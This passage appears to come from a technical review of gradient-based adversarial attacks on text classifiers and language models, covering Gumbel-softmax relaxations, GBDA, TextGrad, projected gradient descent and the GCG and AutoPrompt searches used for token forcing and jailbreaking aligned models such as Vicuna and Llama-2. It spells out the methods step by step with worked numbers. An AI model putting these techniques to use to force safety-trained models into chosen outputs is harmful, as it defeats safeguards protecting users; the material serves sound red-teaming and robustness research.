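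People who train networks with discrete choices inside them face the same problem. Many use the straight-through estimator, which runs the network on a real symbol but computes the gradient as if the choice had been continuous. Liu and colleagues prove that, on average, this amounts to replacing each difference $L(k) - L(i)$ with its first-order estimate, the gradient at $i$ times the step from $i$ to $k$, so the error has the same source.

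They then improve the approximation by averaging the gradients at both ends of the step, a technique called Heun's method. In one dimension the estimate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L'(e(a)) + L'(e(b))\big)\big(e(b) - e(a)\big)$$

For $c$, the slopes are −1 and +1.4, which average 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 3 = +0.6. For $b$, the slopes are −1 and −0.2, so the estimate is −0.6. Both estimates are exact because, as *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes, averaging the gradients at the two endpoints always gives the true difference for a quadratic function.

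An attacker gains nothing from this correction when choosing a single swap, because the program must run the model on $c$ before it can compute the gradient there, and this forward pass already gives the true loss. The correction takes less computation in training because ReinMax, the estimator that Liu and colleagues build on it, needs only the gradient at the symbol that the program has drawn anyway. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that ReinMax is less biased than straight-through but has much higher variance.

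### Comparing the gradient's ranking with the true one

The error bound describes the worst case, and a trained language model might behave much better. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, tested this by computing the true effect of every possible token at a position. They also proved that the token GCG ranks first is the best choice if the loss is linear, so any fault in the ranking must come from the linear approximation.

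They took 20 prompts, each ending in tokens the attacker controls, and randomly picked four of those positions in each prompt. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the model's loss. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes about 2.6 million forward passes. They then ranked the tokens by true loss and compared this ranking with the gradient's ranking and with a random one.

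The measure of agreement was rank-biased overlap. This score is a weighted average of the share of tokens that two ranked lists have in common up to each depth, from the top token down to the whole vocabulary. A score of 1 means the lists are identical.

| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
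| Vicuna-v1.5 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues cite scores that typically exceed 0.90 for attacks on image models. They attribute the difference to distance, because an image attacker makes only small changes while tokens can lie far apart. They conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than random selection. The gradient also takes time to compute, and one step of a greedy search that used it took 85% longer than a step with random candidates.

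The scores are weaker evidence against the gradient than they seem. Wang and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap because it can give more weight to the top of the list, but the random baseline of 0.50 suggests that their version hardly did. Two random orders of 32,000 tokens share almost none of their first few hundred entries, so an average weighted toward the top would be close to zero, while an even average over all depths is 0.50. With even weights, a ranking that put the best 256 tokens in perfect order and shuffled the rest would score only about 0.53. For Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens, it would score about 0.51, less than the gradient did.

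The test therefore shows that the gradient ranks the whole vocabulary little better than chance. It can't establish how well the gradient identifies the few best tokens, which are all an attacker making a shortlist needs.

### Many small gains and a few large ones

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) examined which ranks the improving swaps come from. They worked on feature visualization, the search for an input that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, in this case Gemma 2 2B. Their features were latents from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal state into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The search problem is the same as an attacker's, with the attack loss equal to minus the latent's activation.

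For each of 50 latents, they took the best and worst of six earlier GCG runs and generated new candidates from the prompts those runs had passed through. They drew 64 candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and another 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. They recorded the gradient rank of each candidate that improved the activation.

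Tokens at all ranks of the gradient's 1,024-token shortlist were about equally likely to help, but the total improvement was much larger at the best ranks. This suggests that a few highly ranked tokens are exceptionally good, but most are no better than the rest. An attacker who tries only the top token will therefore often gain little, but testing several highly ranked tokens gives a fair chance of finding a large improvement.

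Because these candidates all came from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, the even counts show only that the order within the shortlist matters little. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common at the better ranks, so choosing from the shortlist still helps.

The pattern differed for candidates drawn from the model's own predictions. Many improvements had excellent gradient ranks, but others clustered at the very bottom, where the gradient predicted the worst results. Most of the tokens there were punctuation and formatting marks, which the gradient estimate seems to undervalue systematically. Part of the pattern may reflect which tokens the model assigns high probability, because ranks with more candidates also tend to have more improvements.

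### Gradient search, beam search and a hybrid

Cardoso and colleagues also compared complete methods on 486 latents from six layers of the model. GCG improved six prompts in parallel. BEAST, a beam search without gradients, built prompts from left to right using tokens with high probability under the model, and kept the 128 best at each step. EPO, an evolutionary method, extends GCG by also rewarding fluent text. Their method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search and then improves the results by swapping tokens. Half of the swaps come from the gradient's shortlist and half from the model's predictions. ADAPT keeps three separate groups of prompts so that variants of one good prompt can't crowd out the rest.

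| Comparison | Share of latents on which the first method reached higher activation |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked so well. Cardoso and colleagues ran each method with settings they considered sensible defaults, so the win rates may partly reflect differences in computation.

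GCG's results depended heavily on luck. In a further test on 50 mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from a fluent starting prompt and three times from one of random tokens. Runs from the same start typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. The fluent start did better in 62% of cases. GCG draws its candidates at random from the shortlist and always moves to the best one it has tested, so different draws can lead it into different local minima, where no swap it tries lowers the loss further.

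When Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG, heavier penalties led to lower activations across the whole set. This does not support the idea that fluent prompts lie in a smoother part of the loss, where a search is less likely to get stuck. Three human raters did not find the prompts easier to interpret with a light penalty, but they found ADAPT's prompts clearly easier to interpret than GCG's.

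### Where the estimate is reliable

The estimate is exact for a linear loss, however far apart the symbols are. Real classifiers usually pass their scores through a curved loss function, but this need not make the ranking of swaps wrong. In a two-class classifier that adds up a weight for each word, the gradient may misjudge how much a swap changes the loss, but it still ranks all swaps correctly because a lower score for the correct class always means a lower attack loss.

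Deep networks can be nearly linear in parts. GCG's better results in the early layers of Gemma would fit this explanation, since fewer nonlinear operations separate those latents from the token embeddings. Cardoso and colleagues didn't measure the curvature, though, and latents in different layers also differ in other ways.

Small distances help too, but they limit what a swap can achieve. With a step of length $s$ straight along the negative gradient, the bound guarantees a fall of at least

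$$\lVert g_i \rVert\, s - \frac{M}{2} s^2$$

This guaranteed fall is largest at $s = \lVert g_i \rVert / M$, half the distance at which the guarantee ends. In the three-token example, that distance is 1.25, close to token $b$. A much closer token would have a more accurate estimate but a smaller gain. A real vocabulary may have no token at the right distance in the right direction, and for a deep network the attacker seldom knows $M$ well enough to calculate that distance.

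## Continuous relaxations and the return to real tokens

A gradient predicts the effect of small changes well, but replacing one token with another is usually a large change. An attacker can instead let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens and adjust the weights in small steps. Recomputing the gradient after each step keeps errors from curvature small. But the attacker still has to submit real tokens, and converting the final mixture back into tokens can undo all the progress made during the descent.

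### The rounding gap

In the three-token example, the embeddings of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 1 and 3, and the attack loss is $-e + 0.4e^2$. Suppose the attacker may use only $a$ and $c$. With a weight of $p$ on $c$ and $1-p$ on $a$, the mixed embedding is $3p$ and the loss is

$$L(3p) = -3p + 3.6p^2$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.417$, where the embedding is 1.25 and the loss is −0.625. The larger weight, 0.583, is on $a$, so rounding returns $a$, whose loss of 0 is the same as the attacker's starting loss. The rounding gap is the rise in loss when a relaxed solution turns back into real symbols, here 0.625. Sampling the token according to the weights would be worse, because it would return $c$, which has a loss of 0.6, 41.7% of the time.

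No rounding rule could have helped, since neither token has a loss below zero. Allowing $b$, whose loss is −0.6, may not help either. Suppose the attacker starts from $a$ and takes small gradient steps on all three weights. After each step, the attacker moves to the nearest weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The derivative for each weight is the slope of the loss times that token's embedding, so each gradient step raises $c$'s weight three times as much as $b$'s. The move to valid weights then cuts $b$'s weight back to zero. The weights settle at the same mixture of $a$ and $c$ as before, and rounding returns $a$ again.

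A mixture of 0.875 on $b$ and 0.125 on $c$ also has an embedding of 1.25 and a loss of −0.625, but it rounds to $b$. The two mixtures have the same relaxed loss because the model receives only the embedding. In a language model with 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the mixture at each position has far more weights than its embedding has coordinates, so many mixtures can have the same loss but round to different tokens.

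### Soft samples from the Gumbel-softmax

The attacker can improve a probability distribution and draw tokens from it, instead of improving one mixture. The exact gradient of the expected loss takes too much computation because it requires the loss of every token. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) proposed an approximation that requires one forward and one backward pass. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same distribution independently.

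For one position, the procedure is as follows:

1. Each token $j$ has an adjustable score $\theta_j$, called a logit, and the softmax of the logits gives the probabilities. Logits of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 give $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
2. For each token, the program draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes the Gumbel noise $\epsilon_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. Draws of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 give noise of 0.09, 1.50 and 0.67.
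3. It adds the noise to the logits, which gives −0.61, 0.30 and −0.94. Picking the token with the largest sum, here $b$, is exactly the same as drawing a token with the probabilities from step 1.
4. Picking the largest sum has no useful derivative, so the program divides the sums by a temperature $T$ and applies the softmax. The result is a soft sample, a set of weights $y$:

$$y_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + \epsilon_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\theta_v + \epsilon_v)/T\big)}$$

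5. The model runs on the mixed embedding $e(y)$, and the backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the logits.

By the chain rule, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{y_k}{T}\, \nabla L\big(e(y)\big)^\top \big(e(k) - e(y)\big)$$

The dot product is again a first-order estimate, here for a move from the current mixture to token $k$. At $T = 1$ the weights of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.24, 0.59 and 0.17, the mixture's embedding is 1.10, and the gradients with respect to the three logits are +0.03, +0.01 and −0.04. The loss falls as the mixture's embedding moves from 1.10 towards 1.25, so gradient descent raises the logit of $c$, even though $c$ is the worst of the three tokens.

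A lower temperature brings the samples closer to real tokens. At $T = 0.1$, the same noise puts a weight of 0.9999 on $b$, while at $T = 5$ the weights are almost even, at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. But a low temperature also makes the gradient erratic, so that most draws barely move the logits and a few move them a long way. In the draw at $T = 0.1$, the gradient's entry for $b$ is about −0.0002, but it would have been −1.5 if the noise had produced a tie between $a$ and $b$.

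Choosing a temperature means trading bias against variance. *The Concrete Distribution* describes the gradients as biased for the original discrete objective, but unbiased and low in variance for a continuous approximation of it. A lower temperature brings the approximation closer to the original objective but raises the variance. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. The schedule may not matter much, since a fixed temperature of 1 was enough in one of their experiments and *The Concrete Distribution* found no important benefit from lowering the temperature.

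### Two other gradient estimators

The straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax runs the model on the real token with the largest sum of logit and Gumbel noise. It uses the soft weights only in the backward pass, so its gradient is still a first-order estimate.

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, doesn't differentiate the model at all. It draws a token $z$, observes its loss and computes

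$$L(z)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_z}{\partial \theta_k}$$

where $\pi_z$ is the probability of the drawn token. On average this equals the exact gradient. An attacker who receives only scores from the target can use it too.

The next table compares the estimators on the draw above, in which $b$ came first. A negative entry means gradient descent raises that token's logit.

| Gradient | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
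|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, for the expected loss | +0.03 | −0.16 | +0.13 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $T = 1$ | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, $T = 1$ | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Score function | +0.30 | −0.42 | +0.12 |

Only the score function has the right sign for all three tokens, but its entries vary greatly between draws. A draw of $a$ would have made every entry zero, and a draw of $c$ would have made them −0.30, −0.18 and +0.48. Jang and colleagues note that the score function's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample, which is a serious problem with a vocabulary of 32,000. Subtracting a typical loss from $L(z)$ reduces the variance.

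In one comparison of the estimators, a network had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using two layers of 20 discrete choices with ten options each. The test loss was 59.0 with the Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through version, 61.8 with the ordinary straight-through estimator and 73.1 with the score function. The three biased estimators thus all had lower losses than the score function, which is unbiased. But an attacker chooses among thousands of options instead of ten, whose embeddings come from a model that somebody else has already trained.

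### A distribution over altered texts

The Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) of Guo and colleagues applies the Gumbel-softmax to whole texts. Every position has its own logits, which form a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per position and one column per token. The attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[L\big(e(\tilde\pi)\big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho(x, \tilde\pi)\Big]$$

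where $\tilde\pi$ is a soft sample of the whole text and $L$ is the margin loss. The second term is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text, and keeps the result fluent. The third penalises changes in meaning. It uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text, compares them as vectors that reflect their context, and gives rare words more weight. Both terms accept mixtures of tokens, so gradient descent can handle them along with the attack loss.

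At each position, the original token starts with a logit of 12 or 15, and every other token starts at zero. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively. The attack then takes 100 gradient steps, each averaging over 10 soft samples.

To return to real text, the program draws a token at every position from the final probabilities. Guo and colleagues point out that some of these texts may fail even when the optimisation succeeds, because it minimises an approximation. They therefore draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first one the classifier misclassifies. Repeated sampling can compensate for the rounding gap, though it doesn't remove it. If only 5% of texts worked, the chance of finding at least one in 100 independent draws would still be 99.4%.

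The sampled tokens may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. A sample might contain the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues measured all their results after re-tokenizing, so the reported accuracies include any resulting loss.

GBDA reportedly reduced BERT's accuracy on news articles from 94.2% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for the best earlier attack. (The paper's results table gives the starting accuracy as 95.1%.) On the same data, it reduced the accuracy of two other language models fine-tuned as classifiers, GPT-2 to 6.6% and XLM to 5.4%. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, similar to the earlier attack.

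GBDA also worked as a transfer attack. With distributions optimised on GPT-2 and up to 1,000 samples per text, it cut BERT's accuracy on news to 8.8% after 107 queries on average. The earlier attack needed 213 queries and used BERT's scores, though it needed fewer queries than GBDA on sentence pairs.

The success rate depends heavily on how strictly the attack preserves meaning. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran GBDA on the same news dataset and succeeded on 70.3% of texts, whereas the accuracies in Guo and colleagues' table imply about 97%. Hou and colleagues set the similarity weight $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ to 200, the top of the range Guo and colleagues searched, because they found that lower values produced very poor text. Hou and colleagues also fine-tuned their own classifier, so the similarity weight may not account for the whole difference.

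### Training a network to propose swaps

GBDA starts a new optimisation for every text. Three years earlier, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had used the same kind of soft samples to train networks that propose swaps for any text. In Gumbel Attack, one network gives each position a probability of being worth changing. A second gives probabilities for the replacement words, which come from the 500 most frequent words.

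During training, soft samples replace both choices so that the target classifier's gradient can reach the two networks. Yang and colleagues add a second training signal by computing the true effect of individual changes for a small part of the data, so the networks learn from real words as well as mixtures. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can train on this second signal alone.

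The attack itself involves no sampling. The program puts the most probable word in each of the $k$ most probable positions. It does not run the target on the result, so it cannot detect or correct a rounding gap. It is faster than Greedy Attack, which Yang and colleagues developed alongside it and which tests each position and then each word at the chosen positions. For a film review of 326 words and five changes, Greedy Attack needs 326 + 5 × 500 = 2,826 evaluations of the target, whereas Gumbel Attack needs none once the networks are trained. Yang and colleagues rate Gumbel Attack's success as medium and Greedy Attack's as the highest among the six methods they compare.

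### Running the model on real tokens during the search

An attacker can also deal with the rounding gap during the search by converting to real tokens at every step. PEZ, a prompt-search method from 2023, keeps a continuous embedding for each position but converts it to a real token each time before running the model (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024, *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*). The gradient at the real token then updates the continuous embedding.

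In the three-token example, the continuous copy starts at 0, where the nearest token is $a$ and the slope is −1. With a step size of 0.3, it moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. Since 0.6 is closer to $b$ than to $a$, the program runs the model on $b$ and finds a loss of −0.6. The copy adds up steps that are each too small to change the token, and here it reaches the token that the mixture method missed.

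The example is kind to PEZ because its tokens lie on a line. Real tokens are scattered through thousands of dimensions, and the nearest one may behave quite differently from the continuous copy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, describe earlier attacks that optimised an embedding and then looked up the nearest word as suffering from high bias. Their own attack uses Gumbel-softmax samples and replaces pieces of words to imitate misspellings. They warn that a successful mixture doesn't guarantee success with its highest-weighted tokens, and so they add a second attack loss, computed on those tokens alone:

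$$L\big(e(\tilde\pi)\big) + \lambda\, L\big(e(\hat\pi)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ puts all the weight at each position on the token with the largest weight in $\tilde\pi$. The first term lets the optimiser explore many tokens at once, and the second penalises mixtures that stop working when each position is reduced to a single token.

TextGrad, the attack that Hou and colleagues propose, draws real texts inside every gradient step. It has one relaxed variable for whether to change each position and another set for which replacement to use, so it can enforce a firm limit on the number of changes. GBDA has no such limit. A language model first suggests replacements for each position, and the search then proceeds as follows:

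1. Treat the relaxed variables as probabilities and draw 20 real texts from them.
2. Compute the gradient at each of these texts and average the results.
3. Update the relaxed variables and move them back to the nearest permitted values.
4. After 20 such steps, draw 20 final texts. Among those that fool the classifier, keep the one that a language model finds most probable.

If all 20 final texts fail, TextGrad restarts from different values, up to ten times. To measure the benefit of sampling, Hou and colleagues removed the restarts, then the sampling as well. They also ran a greedy search with the same candidate words. The table gives attack success rates on BERT in per cent.

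| Dataset | TextGrad without restarts | Without restarts or sampling | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.3 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 91.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 67.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 65.3 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
| AG News (news articles) | 68.9 | 54.2 | 60.4 |

The relaxation did worse than greedy search on all five datasets without sampling, but better on four of them with it. This is the most direct evidence that mixtures mislead the optimiser even on BERT-size classifiers, and that sampling real tokens during optimisation largely corrects the problem. The full method with restarts beat greedy search on all five, though by less than three percentage points on QNLI.

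Many of the successes would not count under a strict definition of an adversarial text. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label 100 altered film reviews that had fooled the classifier. On average, each person gave only 43.5% of the reviews their original label. The figure was slightly lower, 39.75%, for a rival attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Projecting onto the simplex

The probability simplex is the set of all permitted weights for one position. For a vocabulary of three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens. Geisler and colleagues run gradient descent on these weights without Gumbel noise and use two projections to keep the weights near the corners.

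The first projection finds the nearest point on the simplex. If a gradient step leads to weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This removes the third token entirely, which a softmax cannot do because its weights are always above zero.

The second projection limits how evenly the remaining weights may be spread. It uses the Gini index,

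$$1 - \sum_j y_j^2$$

which is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48. To reduce it to 0.32, the program moves them directly away from the even split of 0.5 and 0.5 until they reach 0.8 and 0.2. (The printed pseudocode has this test the wrong way round and would pull concentrated weights back towards an even split.)

After both projections, the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on this real sequence and keeps the best sequence so far. If many steps pass without improvement, the search restarts from the best sequence. In one run on the language model Falcon 7B, the number of tokens per position with non-zero weight fell from about 65,000 to 10.

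Concentrating the weights necessarily shrinks the rounding gap, but this doesn't always help the attacker. With only $a$ and $c$ available, a limit of 0.32 forces at least 0.8 of the weight onto one token. The best relaxed loss then rises from −0.625 to −0.456, and the gap falls from 0.625 to 0.456. Rounding still gives $a$, with a loss of 0, so the gap narrows only because the relaxed solution is worse.

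Geisler and colleagues' test of the second projection is inconclusive. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the attacker's target sequence a higher probability. It averaged 0.085 (standard error 0.010) without the projection and 0.078 (standard error 0.009) with it. A further addition, which lets the search add and remove tokens smoothly, lowered the average from 0.092 to 0.085, a difference also within the standard error.

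Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), another attack from 2024, also relies on concentrating the weights, but it requires more concentration as the run goes on, so early steps can move freely between tokens and later ones have to settle on a few. The loose start matters because a position that holds a single token can change only by a full swap, which brings back the long steps that the relaxation was meant to avoid.

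Researchers disagree about the right way to measure distance on the simplex. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), a paper on choosing a language model's next token, objects that moving to the nearest point assumes ordinary straight-line geometry, which suits probabilities poorly when many of them should be close to zero. It recommends mirror descent, which replaces squared distance with a measure suited to probabilities. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) uses a method of this kind, exponentiated gradient descent:

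$$y_j^{\text{new}} \propto y_j \exp\!\left(-\eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay positive automatically, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. The paper combines this update with a straight-through step, so that the model always receives one real token per position. For an attacker, the choice of geometry has a practical side. The multiplicative update never removes a token completely, while straight-line projection does so constantly. Geisler and colleagues count the resulting zeros as an advantage, since they need a discrete answer.

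### Why results vary on language models

GBDA did well on classifiers, but when Geisler and colleagues used it to make language models produce given sequences, it barely raised the probability of the target. Their own relaxation succeeded on the same models, so continuous relaxation does not in itself prevent such attacks from working. They report that their method was up to ten times faster than GCG at the same level of success, although they tried 128 configurations of it and describe no such search for GCG.

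Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Their method did almost as well without the second projection and the variable length, so these two additions cannot explain most of the gain. But the method also differs from GBDA in checking a real sequence at every step and restarting from the best one. Geisler and colleagues did not test these features separately, and Hou and colleagues' results on classifiers suggest that returning to real tokens matters a good deal.

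Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) offer another explanation in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*: plain gradient descent accepts steps that make the real loss worse and often cannot recover. To avoid this, they built a hybrid called Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG). It keeps logits for every position and fixes the Gumbel noise so that the logits define a single real prompt rather than a distribution. Each step updates the logits at one random position, draws new noise there and runs the model on the resulting real token. SGCG keeps the change only if its loss is the lowest among the most recent candidates.

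Wang, Wang and Shang tested this rule by removing it from a search for prompts that help the language model OPT-350M classify reviews. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on SST-2, from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon reviews and from 84.7% to 81.7% on Yelp reviews. It rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on the film-review dataset IMDB, where they suspect that the stricter search with the rule overfits its few training examples. The greedy rule has therefore been tested as an explanation, but only for classification prompts on a small model.

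On the larger model, GPT-2 Large, the ordinary Gumbel-softmax trailed GCG on all six datasets tested, scoring 50.1% against GCG's 67.0% on one that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. On OPT-350M, it is unclear which method did better on that dataset, because two tables in the paper disagree. One lists 76.8% for the Gumbel-softmax and 70.7% for GCG. The other, which uses 20-token prompts, lists the same 70.7% for GCG but only 54.6% for the Gumbel-softmax. One of the two Gumbel-softmax figures is probably wrong.

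The difficulty of the goal must also matter. Any wrong label is enough to fool a classifier, and the original text already fills most positions with suitable words. Token forcing requires the model to output particular tokens out of tens of thousands. Wang, Wang and Shang tried to make language models produce either one or three random tokens. They compared GCG and SGCG with an embedding-projection method that, like PEZ, converts to real tokens at every step. The table gives each method's accuracy in forcing the targets, in per cent.

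| Model and target | Embedding projection | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, one token | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2, one token | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Vicuna, three tokens | 15.3 | 45.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-2, three tokens | 19.4 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

GCG and SGCG did much worse on three-token targets than on single tokens with both models. Embedding projection also did worse on Vicuna, but its accuracy on Llama-2 rose from 0% to 19.4%, so target length can't fully explain the results. Embedding projection forced a single token 80% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama-2. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so differences in size or architecture are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also shows that running the model on real tokens at every step is not enough by itself.

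Another plausible but untested explanation is that GBDA draws each position independently, so its distribution cannot represent words that work only in combination. Suppose both "not good" and "really bad" would work for the attacker, and the distribution gives each of the four words a probability of one half at its position. Half of the draws will then be "not bad" or "really good". When the attack changes only a few words of an existing text, 100 draws can include many such failures and still contain a success. A trigger of 20 free positions has no original words to keep, and even if each position had a 90% chance of receiving the right token, all 20 would be right in only 12% of draws.

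## Greedy coordinate methods that check the gradient's candidates

Greedy coordinate methods have no rounding gap because they compute the loss only on real token sequences. Each step uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on the shortlisted inputs and keeps the one with the lowest attack loss. A coordinate is a position in the input, and a step normally changes only one. If the gradient's first-order estimate is poor, the search can waste forward passes or leave a good swap off the shortlist, but it still computes the true loss of a swap before making it.

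Checking every swap would make the gradient unnecessary. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) describes such a search for token forcing with random targets. The search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the best and moves on to the next. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, going through the input once takes 640,000 forward passes. A standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates and can make up to 500 token swaps.

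### From HotFlip+ to GCG

Gil and colleagues added exact checks to HotFlip in 2019. Their HotFlip+ keeps a beam of three altered comments and estimates the effect of every possible character flip on each. It runs the toxicity classifier only on flips whose estimate is better than the worst estimate in the beam. A flipped comment then enters the beam if its measured toxicity is lower than that of the most toxic comment there. Each flip took about 28 times as long as in plain HotFlip with a beam of one.

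Gil and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the searches. The network trained on HotFlip+ needed 5.05 flips per comment, compared with 7.5 for the one trained on HotFlip with a beam of ten. The HotFlip+ network had fewer training examples, so its better result probably comes from the quality of the checked flips.

HotFlip+ has no fixed limit on the number of checks, whereas the search that Wallace and colleagues published the same year for finding universal triggers checks a shortlist of fixed length. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted that search to study what language models learn before they are trained for a particular task. Its prompts consist of a text, a few trigger tokens and a blank. To classify a film review, the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to positive and negative words in the blank.

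At each step, AutoPrompt shortlists the tokens with the best gradient estimates for one trigger position (10 or 100 tokens in the film-review experiments) and runs the model with each in place. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and evaluates the shortlist on another. If both stages used the same examples, a token that suited them by chance could pass both. It also tests each step's prompt on a further set of examples and returns the best prompt from the whole search. With these prompts, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the researchers' handwritten prompt. The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

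ARCA, a 2023 method for auditing language models, also works on one position at a time. Its main change is to average several gradients before making the shortlist.

GCG makes a shortlist for every position. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, call this a "seemingly minor change" from AutoPrompt, which picks the position before evaluating any candidates. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) had already described a similar search, which evaluates the 50 best tokens at every position and makes the best swap overall. For a 20-token input, this takes 1,000 forward passes per step, and the number grows with the length of the input. GCG evaluates a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, so the number it evaluates doesn't depend on the length.

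### One step of GCG

For token forcing, the attack loss is the negative log-probability of the target tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$ given the input $x$:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1})$$

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used for an input with 20 free positions, each step works as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current input to get the gradient for every token at every position.
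2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest first-order estimates. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps, each time picking a position at random and then a token at random from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on the 512 resulting inputs and compute the attack loss of each.
5. Move to the input with the lowest loss.

The search repeats this 500 times. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the 512 candidates are about 0.08% of the possible single-token swaps. The program never compares estimates at different positions, so it doesn't matter if the gradient is much larger at one position than at another.

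Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, both at a batch size of 512. They tried to make models output exact strings averaging 16 tokens. GCG succeeded in 88% of attempts on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2, while AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% and 3%. When many different outputs counted as success, the two methods succeeded almost equally often on Vicuna, GCG in 99% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 95%.

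The equal batch size favours GCG slightly. AutoPrompt's shortlist for one position has 256 tokens, so a batch of 512 contains at most 256 different swaps. GCG draws from 5,120 swaps, and its batch contains about 487 different ones on average.

The choice of position may matter more. Suppose 51 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps, or 1%, would lower the loss. If all 51 are at the same position, AutoPrompt can find one only when it picks that position, which happens in one step out of 20 if it picks at random. GCG finds one in 99% of steps. If the 51 are spread evenly, with two or three at each position, both methods almost always find one. Zou and colleagues didn't report how improving swaps were distributed, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

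### How a poor ranking can be good enough

As Wang and colleagues found, the gradient ranks the whole vocabulary little better than chance. GCG can still make progress, because it needs only one good swap among its 512 candidates. If a share $q$ of the swaps it draws from would lower the loss, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{512}$$

The table also gives the expected number of improving steps in a run, assuming $q$ stays constant. Its last column is for a search with half as many candidates per step and twice as many steps.

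| Share of improving swaps | Chance of an improvement per step | Improving steps, 500 steps with 512 candidates | Improving steps, 1,000 steps with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| 0.02% | 10% | 49 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 92% | 462 | 723 |
| 1% | 99% | 497 | 924 |

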